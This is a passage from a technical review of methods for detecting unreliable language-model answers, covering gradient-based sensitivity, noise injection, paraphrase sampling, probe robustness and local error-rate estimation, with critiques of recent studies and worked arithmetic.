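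For a 20-token question and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, *J* would have about 336 million entries. Backpropagation avoids building it and produces *J*ᵀ*w* directly.

The bound describes the worst possible direction, and random perturbations usually have a much smaller effect. The embeddings of the same 20-token question contain 81,920 numbers, so a random step of size 0.3 typically changes the log-odds by only about 1/286 of the maximum (286 is the square root of 81,920). Even with a gradient norm of 5, that moves the score by less than 0.001. A random test can therefore make an answer look much less sensitive than a worst-case test would.

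Most of the experiments below differentiate or perturb the language model's own predictions rather than a probe's score, so they are only indirect evidence that a large ‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖ would identify a probe's misses.

### A bound on prompt sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply the same inequality to the probability of the next token. For two prompts with the same meaning,

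change in log probability ≤ about gradient norm × distance between hidden states

They calculated both factors at every layer of 11 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The prompts combined 12 templates, such as "Please answer the following question", with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance between hidden states grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the bound grew with it.

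Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to prompts because the models spread equivalent prompts apart. But the comparison is uneven because they scaled only the image vectors to length 1 before measuring distances. They can't have scaled the language model's hidden states, since two vectors of length 1 can't be 70 apart. Hidden states often get longer from layer to layer, which could account for some of the growth in distance.

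They tested the role of the distance by steering. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from an equivalent prompt, then let the remaining layers run. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability between the two prompts was 2.49 (a factor of 12 in probability). Replacing the hidden state cut the difference to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 halfway through, and 0.73 (a factor of 2) three-quarters of the way through.

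The result confirms that the hidden state carries the effect of the wording, but it was almost guaranteed. A replacement after the last layer would make the two predictions identical, so later replacements should leave smaller differences. The result doesn't show that the bound is tight, or that a large gradient on one prompt predicts a large change on another. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also switched between right and wrong answers more often when the template changed. This evidence is more relevant, but each family had only two or three models.

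At the layer a linear probe reads, the log-odds change by exactly *w*·Δ*h*, where Δ*h* is the difference between the two hidden states, so no bound is needed. If both prompts have been run, their scores can be compared directly. The gradient is therefore useful only as a substitute for running the second prompt.

### Uncertainty as a squared gradient

The gradient with respect to the model's weights can be used to estimate second-order uncertainty. If *g* is the gradient of any output and Σ is the covariance of the weights, the variance of the output is approximately *g*ᵀΣ*g*. The posterior variance of a linear probe's log-odds is a special case, in which *g* is the hidden state.

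A language model has far too many weights for anyone to compute Σ in full. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, replace it with the simplest possible assumption, that every weight has the same variance σ² and varies independently of the others. The formula then becomes

epistemic uncertainty ≈ σ²‖*g*‖²

The value of σ² is unknown, but it doesn't affect the ranking of answers from a single model, so the method sets it to 1. For an answer with several tokens, *g* is the gradient of the average token probability. The method measures aleatoric uncertainty as *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability the model gave to a token, averaged over the answer.

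Assuming equal variance in all weight directions would work poorly for a linear probe, because the variance of its output would then depend only on the squared length of the hidden state and ignore the training data. Grünefeld and colleagues defend the assumption for very large networks, arguing that the data constrain only a small share of the possible directions and that the weights keep roughly the same prior variance in all the others.

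They also argue that a bad estimate of Σ can be worse than none, because language models' training data are usually unavailable and a substitute introduces bias. In a test with a small text classifier, they estimated Σ from newsgroup posts on a single topic, and the resulting uncertainty was misleadingly low on that topic. The equal-variance ranking correlated at 0.979 with the ranking based on all the data, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for the single-topic estimates. On toy classification problems, where they could approximate the true posterior by simulation, the rank correlation with the squared gradient ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

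Grünefeld and colleagues then used the measures to predict whether four language models' answers were correct. The table gives average AUROC.

| Measure | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient (epistemic) | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Token probabilities (aleatoric) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Model's own verdict | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The combination did best on TruthfulQA, but its score of 0.63 is strong only relative to the other rows. Most of that score comes from token probabilities, which need no gradient. On TriviaQA, the squared gradient performed close to chance, and adding it to the token probabilities made no significant difference.

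Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA sets popular misconceptions against true answers, so small changes in the weights can change which one the model favours, whereas a model can recall a false trivia fact without any such conflict. This explanation is consistent with the mathematics. When a model chooses between two tokens, the gradient of *P* contains the factor *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when *P* is 0.5 but about 0.01 when *P* is 0.99. Confident errors therefore tend to have small gradients, as do confident right answers.

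The measure also transfers badly between models. A classifier trained on the uncertainty estimates from three of the models performed at or below chance on the fourth. The measure's main practical advantage is speed, since it was 46 to 107 times faster to compute than the methods that sample extra answers.

### Grad Detect

Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, use the direction of the gradient and ignore its size. Their method has four steps:

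- Append a fixed response to the question, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and compute the model's loss on that response.
- Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to one set of weights in every layer.
- Compare each layer's gradient with average gradients from questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles.
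- Feed the similarities from all the layers to a small neural network, which predicts the outcome.

They tested it on 11 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. On trivia, its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy, 0.73 to 0.79 for output confidence and 0.69 to 0.77 for a probe. Predicting whether the model would decline to answer was much easier, with accuracy of 94% or more.

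The probe was a weak baseline because it read only the last layer, and Lee and colleagues found that middle layers work better. A well-chosen layer might have narrowed the gap. Grad Detect also gives every answer to a question the same score, as a probe that reads only the prompt does, because it computes the gradient from the question and a fixed response rather than the model's actual answer. Its AUROC does not reveal this limitation.

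The useful signal is spread through the model, and most of what one group of layers contains is available from another. According to the paper, the last five layers hold over 97% of the signal. In the measurement behind this claim, using only the last five layers kept 98 to 99% of the full method's accuracy, but using only the first five kept 96 to 97%. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 76.8% with all layers, 75.7% with the last five and 74.6% with the first five. The classes were balanced, so guessing would have given 50%. Counting only the accuracy above that, the last five layers kept 96% and the first five kept 92%.

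Computing gradients for only the last five layers saves time. On Qwen2.5-3B, Kamat and colleagues measured 45 milliseconds for an ordinary forward pass, 68 with gradients for the last five layers, and 92 with gradients for all layers. They reported 450 milliseconds for semantic entropy with ten answers.

### Noise on the embeddings

Sensitivity can also be measured without a gradient, by adding random noise to the input and seeing how the output changes. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, do this to find the step at which a chain of reasoning goes wrong. They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every number in the embeddings of the question and the finished response, then recompute the log probability of each token in the response. They repeat this 20 times and use the variance of each token's log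 probability as its sensitivity. Each token depends only on earlier ones, so each repetition needs only a single pass to cover the whole response.

One example is a puzzle about football players who swap positions. Claire should end up as right midfielder, but the model writes "left" with a probability of 0.773, too high for output confidence to flag the error. In one perturbed run, that probability fell to 0.696, while the probability of "right" rose from 0.222 to 0.295. By contrast, the word "At" at the start of a later sentence had a probability of only 0.252, because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well. With noise, it was almost unchanged at 0.248. Output confidence does not distinguish a free choice of wording from doubt about the reasoning, but in this case the noise test did.

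A second version uses a gradient to find whether raising or lowering each number in the embeddings would reduce the probability of the whole response. It then moves each number by 0.0001 in that direction and measures how far each token's log probability falls. This takes one backward pass and one forward pass.

For the main test, Wen and colleagues collected 300 mathematics responses and 300 logic responses with reasoning errors from each of three models. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step, and people agreed with it in 93.9% of the 180 cases they checked. The table shows how often each method rated that step among the 10% most uncertain.

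| Method | Llama, maths | Qwen, maths | Mistral, maths | Llama, logic | Qwen, logic | Mistral, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Noise on the model's weights | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Random embedding noise | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Worst-direction step | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

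The worst-direction step did best in every column, though it still missed the first error more than half the time. It also found correct steps that the model might easily have got wrong. When Llama rewrote its correct steps, the step this method flagged as riskiest went wrong 31% of the time in both mathematics and logic, compared with 22% in mathematics and 20% in logic for the step flagged by token probability.

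The method was much weaker on facts. When the models wrote short biographies of celebrities, its AUROC for detecting false claims was between 0.58 and 0.68, while comparing several sampled biographies gave 0.78 to 0.89. Wen and colleagues suggest that factual errors arise differently from reasoning errors. A reasoning step depends on the text before it, so disturbing that text can expose a weak inference, but a false date may depend mostly on what the model learned in training. They also warn that sensitivities may not be comparable between responses, so a single threshold for all questions would be hard to justify.

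### Combining noise with a gradient

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) target confident factual errors. They hypothesise that a model learns a well-supported fact from many contexts, so the loss around it is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect it. A memorised error would instead depend on a precise setting of the weights, which makes the loss around it sharp.

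To test an answer, they use a separate program to find the name in it, such as "Christopher Nolan", and compute the gradient of the loss on that name with respect to the weights in the model's last layer. They then add noise to the question's embeddings and compute the gradient again:

sensitivity = ‖original gradient‖ × (1 − cosine similarity of the two gradients)

On trivia answers from Llama-3-8B, the method's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Liew and colleagues also ran a harder test, using only questions that the model answered consistently across five attempts. In that test, across two models and three question sets, the method's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy.

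This is promising for the errors that consistency checks miss, but there are reasons for caution. Semantic entropy's AUROC should have been close to 0.5 if the answers had been consistent, so the filter probably let some variation through. The comparison also left out trained probes, which other studies found can detect confident errors. The paper reports that performance fluctuates by less than 2% as the size of the noise varies, but for Llama-2-7B on questions about Wikipedia passages, AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80.

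The formula also doesn't quite fit the theory, because the derivation assumes that the original gradient is zero. If it were, the sensitivity would be zero too, however sharp the loss. In practice the gradient is larger when the model gives the name a lower probability, so the measure probably partly reflects output confidence. Liew and colleagues note that the measure may also flag true but obscure facts, because a model may memorise them from a few examples, as it does errors.

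### Noise and pushes inside the model

Adding noise to a model's activations tests whether its answer changes when the computation is disturbed. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* reports a trial on 1,319 school mathematics problems with Llama-2-7B-chat. For each of ten attempts, the researchers drew random numbers between 0 and 0.07 and added them to activations in layers 20 to 32. They used the same numbers in every layer because independent noise might partly cancel out. They then counted how often each final answer appeared and computed the entropy of that distribution.

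With ordinary random sampling and no noise, this entropy detected wrong majority answers with an AUROC of 0.716. Adding noise raised the AUROC to 0.761, and the share of majority answers that were right stayed about the same, at 24%. When noise was the only source of randomness, the resulting entropy had a correlation of 0.58 with the entropy from ordinary sampling, so the two overlap but are not interchangeable. The gain is worthwhile for a service that already samples ten answers, since adding noise takes almost no extra computation. A service that uses only a probe would have to generate nine more answers.

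Moving a hidden state in a specific direction takes less computation than generating ten answers. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) moves the hidden state after the last layer in the direction that lowers the probability of the chosen token fastest. The method does this in five steps, up to a distance of 20, and records how the output changes, including how far the hidden state has to move before a different token becomes the most likely. A small neural network uses these measurements to estimate whether the answer is correct.

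The gains depended on the type of question. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the method's AUROC was 0.816 for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.653 for the better of two rival methods. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.771, the same as the better rival. On open-ended versions of the questions, one rival did better on both of these models. Calibration was good, with an expected calibration error between 0.042 and 0.087 in all 12 combinations of model and test.

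The push comes after the last layer, so it affects only the final conversion of the hidden state into token probabilities. It measures how strongly the model favored one token over the others, but not whether a different prompt would have led to a different hidden state. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that one of the most useful inputs to their classifier was the entropy of the token probabilities before any push, a standard measure of output confidence.

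### Where small steps mislead

A gradient gives the rate of change at a single point, and that rate can change quickly nearby. In the earlier example, a gradient norm of 0.5 and a perturbation of 0.3 could raise the score from 0.2 to at most 0.23. Suppose the log-odds also curve upward in that direction, with a second derivative of 40. The curvature adds ½ × 40 × 0.3² = 1.8 to the log-odds, and the score reaches 0.64. The answer would have seemed safe under the first-order estimate. Liu and Chu's distance of 70 between hidden states may well be outside the range where the approximation holds.

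Real rewordings differ from small random steps. Replacing "title" with "award" swaps one embedding for another, and adding a word changes the number of embeddings, so there may be no simple difference δ to measure. What counts as small also varies between studies. With 4,096 numbers per embedding, Wen and colleagues' noise moves each token by a distance of about 0.06, while Liew and colleagues' main setting moves it by about 6.4. The worst-case step may also lead to embeddings that no text could produce, so a large gradient could be a false alarm about an answer that every sensible rewording would leave unchanged. Paraphrase tests are therefore still needed.

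A stable answer can still be false. An answer based on a strong false association may stay the same under both noise and a targeted perturbation, and a small embedding gradient would then make the wrong answer look reliable. Liew and colleagues' results suggest that some confident errors are fragile in ways that repeated answers don't reveal, but a small gradient is no reason to lower a high score.

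A backward pass also takes time and memory. For Llama-3.1-8B, Wen and colleagues measured 0.28 seconds for the worst-direction step and 0.90 seconds for 20 random perturbations, compared with 12.79 seconds to generate the response. The backward pass used about 3 gigabytes of extra memory. These additions are modest for a long response but proportionally larger for a one-word answer, where Kamat and colleagues' full method doubled the time of a forward pass.

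Calculating the gradient only for answers that could plausibly cross the threshold can save computation. With a threshold of 0.5 and a perturbation of size 0.3, an answer that scores 0.2 needs a gradient norm of at least 4.6 to cross, and one that scores 0.01 needs at least 15.3.

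## Testing sensitivity by rewording the question

A paraphrase test asks the model the same question in several wordings and checks whether the model's answer, its confidence in that answer, or the probe's score changes. In this table, the first row is the real York example and the others are invented.

| Wording | Answer | Stated confidence | Probe's score, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | York | 85% | 0.335 |
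| First rewording | York | 60% | 0.34 |
| Second rewording | York | 85% | 0.55 |
| Third rewording | Glasgow | 85% | 0.15 |

Comparing only the answers would catch the third rewording and miss the other two. When the answer changes, a change in the score is not a fault, because a good probe should score Glasgow lower than York. Testing the score alone requires holding the answer fixed, for example by pairing York with each new wording and reading the hidden state again.

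### How often the answer changes

An early measure of prompt sensitivity comes from Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, who studied models that sort texts into classes. They averaged the model's predictions over many rewordings of the instructions and computed a normalised entropy:

sensitivity = −[sum of *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*) over all classes] / ln *C*

Here *P*(*c*) is the average probability of class *c*, and *C* is the number of classes. The result is 0 if every wording leads to the same class and 1 if the predictions spread evenly over all classes. If there are six classes and 30 wordings split evenly between two classes, the result is ln 2 / ln 6, or about 0.39.

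The measure needs no answer key, so it can help find inputs that a model handles badly. In a task that sorts questions by type, the ten examples with the highest sensitivity for Llama-3-70B all asked for dates, which belonged in the class "Number". Errica and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that dates belong in that class, and correct classifications rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. But a model that chose the same wrong class under every wording would have a sensitivity of 0.

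For open questions, the best evidence comes from *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks on meaning. They turned off random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the wording.

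Rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, but results on individual questions changed far more. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 was right on 52.3% of the original questions and on 52.7% when the researchers took the most common result across all wordings of each question. These figures are close because gains and losses almost cancelled out. The result on the original wording differed from the most common one for 16% of questions, and 31% of questions had mixed results.

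These figures miss some changed answers. On factual questions, Faghih and colleagues recorded only whether the model was right, wrong or declined to answer, so a switch from York to Leeds would not register if both were wrong, though a switch from York to "I don't know" would. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of the question. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample asked exactly the same thing. If 5% of paraphrases changed the meaning and each question had five paraphrases, about 23% of questions would have at least one that did, which could inflate the share with mixed results.

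Results are similar on multiple-choice tests. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 15% to 30% of questions got more than one answer across the original wording and five paraphrases.

### Sampling over paraphrases

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats prompt sensitivity as a generalisation error. The right answer to a question depends on its meaning, but training teaches a model to continue particular sequences of tokens. A model that has overfitted to those sequences gives different answers to questions that mean the same thing. Sampling ten answers to one wording therefore measures the model's uncertainty about that wording, which may be a poor guide to its uncertainty about the question.

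Their remedy is to average over wordings. If a question can take *m* equivalent forms, they define

answer distribution for the question = (1/*m*) × sum of the answer distributions for each form

In practice, researchers sample a few paraphrases of the question and a few answers to each. The formula gives every phrasing equal weight, although people use some much more often than others.

They also separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness. They represent each answer as a vector, based on how similar the answers are to one another, and split the variance:

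total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the averages for each wording

Errica and colleagues' entropy doesn't distinguish variation within a wording from variation between wordings. A model that answers York and Glasgow equally often under every wording gets the same entropy as one that always answers York to half the wordings and Glasgow to the rest. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) treats consistency under rewording and variety among repeated answers as separate signals.

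Cox and colleagues kept the number of answers at 12 and varied how many wordings of the question they came from. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (real search queries). The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers using the total variance.

| Model and questions | 1 wording | 2 wordings | 3 wordings | 4 wordings | 6 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.864 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
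| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.702 | 0.708 | 0.711 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.781 | 0.779 | 0.779 |

Paraphrasing the question raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05 for the two chat models and by almost nothing for the base model, which was not trained as an assistant. It can also save computation: for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, six answers to six wordings gave an AUROC of 0.849, better than twelve answers to one wording. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, whereas raising the sampling temperature improved AUROC only by making the answers worse.

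Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but they report only AUROC, which measures ranking.

They conclude that training a model as an assistant makes it more sensitive to wording. With two wordings and six answers to each, differences between wordings made up 38% of the variance for Llama 2 Chat on TriviaQA and 34% for the base model, compared with about 17% expected by chance. This gap is small and comes from one pair of 2023 models. It could also arise because assistant training tends to make repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. That reduces the variance within each wording, so the share between wordings would rise even if wording mattered no more than before.

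Self-consistent errors may survive rewording too, and paraphrase sampling would then make them look safer than they are.

### Confidence in an answer that stays the same

A model's confidence in the same answer can change with the wording of the prompt. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), two models judged the same finished answers under several equivalent prompts. The probability they gave to an answer being true changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8 solely because of the prompt. Each model made fewer than ten errors, too few to tell whether confidence changed more for wrong answers.

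Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared ten confidence methods on eleven models. They defined three measures:

- Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence when the prompt changes but the answer's meaning does not.
- Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across differently phrased answers with the same meaning, all to one prompt.
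- Sensitivity is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

They averaged each measure over all the questions. A high value is good for every measure, so "sensitivity" is desirable here, unlike prompt sensitivity. If a model answers York on one run and Glasgow on the next, the confidence should change.

A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows why the third measure is needed. They gave each simulated question a difficulty and built an estimator that output only that difficulty. It had a respectable AUROC of 0.83 and calibration error of 0.01, but its sensitivity was 0 because it gave every answer to the same question the same score.

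Two of the ten methods were probes on the last layer. One reads the end of the answer, following Azaria and Mitchell, and the other reads the end of the question, following Kadavath and colleagues. The table gives results for five of the ten methods, with science exam questions (SciQ) first in each cell and questions about a wide range of entities (PopQA) second.

| Method | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
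|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.75 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Output confidence | 0.68 / 0.84 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| Model's own verdict | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.07 |

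The probe at the end of the answer had the best AUROC of all ten methods on both question sets, but the worst robustness. Its robustness was 0.89, meaning that its score typically varied by 0.11 between prompts, enough to move many answers across a threshold. The probe at the end of the question was more robust but had no sensitivity, because it reads the hidden state before there is an answer. It still had the best average rank over all the measures.

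A method can get a high robustness figure just because its scores hardly vary. One method based on the model's attention had a robustness of 0.99 on SciQ, but its AUROC was only 0.55. A fairer measure would divide the variation between prompts by the variation between questions. Sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation, since an estimator that guessed 0 or 1 at random in the simulation had a sensitivity of 0.18, although its stability was only 0.72.

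Xia and colleagues reworded only the instruction, with variants such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Rewording the question itself could well change the probe's score more.

### What altered text does to the hidden states

A probe can fail on reworded text because its weights don't suit the new hidden states, or because those states no longer separate true from false. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training a new probe on each altered version of their data. They used ten models and four sets of true and false statements, which they altered with typos, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish.

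They measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but it fell steadily as perplexity rose. This decline appeared on all four datasets and, to varying degrees, across the model families. It was about as steep on questions the model normally answered correctly as on the full set.

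Haller and colleagues conclude that models recognise truth partly by its resemblance to text seen in training, but their own results complicate this. Translation hardly changed perplexity but reduced AUROC more than most other changes did, and subjects with more familiar text were not reliably more robust. Heavy typos may also destroy information that any reader would need, such as the spelling of a name. The researchers left out natural paraphrases because it is hard to generate ones that keep the meaning and still look unfamiliar, so the study doesn't measure the effect of ordinary rewording.

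Two other studies tested whether a trained probe carries over:

- *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on prompts that ask whether a statement is correct. Their weights pointed in largely different directions, and probes for factual statements carried over less well than probes for arithmetic. But probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned, which suggests that having an instruction matters more than how it is phrased.
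- *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a far worse result. A direction with an AUROC above 0.999 on the original questions fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased ones. The researchers had trained these models on wrong answers, so the result is a weak guide to the mistakes of ordinary models.

### Changing what counts as true

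Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, kept the wording of the statements and changed the definition of truth. They used sixteen models and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The statements included true ones, false ones, fictional ones that had probably appeared in the models' training data ("Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean"), and synthetic ones about invented things ("Norminsk is in Jamoates").

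The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved the synthetic statements into the "true" class, retrained the probe, and counted "retractions", the genuinely true statements that the probe had accepted before and now rejected. In a parallel test without a probe, they put 100 synthetic or fictional statements in the prompt as context and asked the model whether a true statement was correct. The table gives retractions as a share of all the true statements tested.

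| Test | Added statements | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Synthetic | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Probe | Fictional | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Probe | Random numbers | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Model's answer | Synthetic | 36.3% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| Model's answer | Fictional | 26.1% | 24.6% | 18.4% |

Synthetic statements disrupted the probe more than fictional ones in every case. For word meanings, the retrained probe no longer accepted 47% of the true statements it had previously accepted. For cities, however, the effect of synthetic statements was small and barely larger than when random numbers replaced the hidden states, so most of it may come from relabelling any data at all.

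The two halves of the table measure different things. In the probe test, only the probe's training labels changed, while the model and its hidden states stayed the same. The retractions therefore show that invented statements lie close to true ones in the hidden-state space. This is a concern for reliability probes because a confident answer about an obscure subject could lie in the same region. In the other test, the model's answers changed, but the prompt also changed by 100 sentences. Neither test shows how a probe's score responds to an ordinary rewording.

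### Predicting sensitivity before the answer

Running every question in several wordings is slow. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tried to predict sensitivity from a hidden state instead. They wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail. One problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the floor area of the laboratory, and asks for the kinetic energy. A computer algebra system confirmed for each family that the detail could not affect the answer.

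Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, for all four floor areas, but the probability it assigned to that answer was 2.8 times as high at 10 square metres as at 80. Mishra and colleagues labelled a family sensitive if changing the detail cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65 relative to the first version. They fixed this threshold before training any probe. By this definition, Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 families and Llama-3.1-8B on 32. Only 25 families were sensitive for both models.

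The label describes the model's confidence in the right answer, not whether its answer changes. For example, one problem has a right answer of 6.928 newton-metres and mentions an unrelated torque of 6.9. Llama answered 8 in all four versions, yet the family counts as sensitive. Qwen was also wrong every time, and its probability for the right answer fell from about 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²⁴. Both probabilities are so small that the change has no practical effect on what the model writes. The label also depends on which version comes first, because only decreases in probability count.

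The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 135 families by training on 134, scoring the one left out, and repeating this for each family. In the next table, the "positive" case is a sensitive family rather than a wrong answer. The last column gives the share of sensitive families missed at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of stable families.

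| Predictor | AUROC | Missed at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity probe | 0.760 | 71% |
| Ordinary correctness probe | 0.766 | not reported |
| Fitted entropy | 0.727 | 64% |
| Nine output and text measures combined | 0.705 | 86% |
| Comparing outputs for two versions | 0.668 | not reported |
| Words in the prompt | 0.651 | not reported |

Fitted entropy is a classifier trained on the spread of the model's probabilities for its next token. The sensitivity probe leads it by 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141), so the data don't show that either is better. Of 70 sensitive families, the probe missed 50 and entropy missed 45, but that difference is just as uncertain. Entropy needs only the output probabilities, so it is the more practical choice unless a larger test favours the probe.

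Reaching 0.760 also requires four runs, because it comes from averaging the hidden states of all four versions. A probe that reads a single version reached 0.747. Both figures are for the best of 28 layers, and the intervals don't account for that selection. Even so, the single-version probe did better than comparing the outputs for two versions, which can't detect a loss of confidence when the answer stays the same.

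The probe seems to have learned to recognise types of problem rather than a general reliance on shortcuts. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on irrelevant variables such as the floor area and tested it on distractors in the same units as the answer, its AUROC was 0.451. The reverse gave 0.511. It gave one electrical problem a 97% chance of being sensitive, although the irrelevant detail never lowered the probability of the right answer. On 15 families written after training, its AUROC was 0.820 overall but only 0.667 and 0.688 within the two types of problem they contained. One type was mostly sensitive and the other mostly stable, so the probe could raise its overall AUROC just by telling them apart.

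### Whether sensitivity is separate from difficulty

Sensitivity is by definition different from difficulty. Qwen got the kinetic energy problem right every time and was still sensitive to the floor area. But it is harder to predict the two separately. The correctness probe was trained without sensitivity labels, yet it identified sensitive families as well as the probe built for that purpose. Evidently, irrelevant details affect the model most on the problems it is likely to fail.

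Mishra and colleagues argue that their probe detects more than question difficulty. When they removed the part of its score that the correctness probe's score could explain, its AUROC fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. This is reasonable evidence, but the correctness probe measures difficulty imperfectly, so the remaining 0.738 could reflect sensitivity to rewording, difficulty that the correctness probe missed, or both.

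If a reliability probe already gives high scores to questions on which the model is sensitive to rewording, a separate sensitivity flag will mostly repeat its warnings. As with second-order uncertainty, the flag is useful only if sensitive answers are wrong more often than others with the same *p*. Mishra and colleagues don't report this comparison, so we don't know whether their probe would catch wrong answers that a correctness probe misses.

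## Finding the kinds of question on which the model fails

The language model may often be wrong about a certain kind of question, or the probe may have seen few graded examples of it. Either problem makes a low score less trustworthy. A question can have one, both or neither, as these invented examples show.

| | Probe trained on many similar questions | Probe trained on few similar questions |
|---|---|---|
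| Model usually right | Capital cities | National currencies |
| Model often wrong | Dates of minor battles | Cities of culture |

Only graded answers can show which row a question belongs in. The right-hand column has hardly any graded answers, so a system can detect that the probe lacks data there but can't tell whether the gap is harmless or contains questions on which the model fails.

### Error rates among similar questions

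The most direct way to find the kinds of question on which a model fails is to check how it did on similar questions. A system can store the model's hidden state for every graded question, find the stored states closest to that of a new question, and count how many of those questions the model got wrong. A raw count from a few questions is unreliable, so it helps to start from the model's overall error rate and adjust it using that count.

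Suppose the model gets 10% of all questions wrong. A Beta(1, 9) distribution has an average of 0.10, and using it as a prior has the same effect as starting with ten graded answers, one of them wrong. The estimate for a new question is then

local error rate = (1 + wrong neighbours) / (10 + all neighbours)

| | Many close neighbours | Few close neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among neighbours | 20 of 50 | 2 of 5 |
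| Raw error rate | 40% | 40% |
| Estimate | 21/60 = 0.35 | 3/15 = 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.06 | 0.10 |

An error rate measured on a few questions needs a larger correction than one measured on many. If the model were wrong 10% of the time on every kind of question, about 8% of groups of five would still contain two or more errors by chance, but a group of 50 would almost never contain 20 or more.

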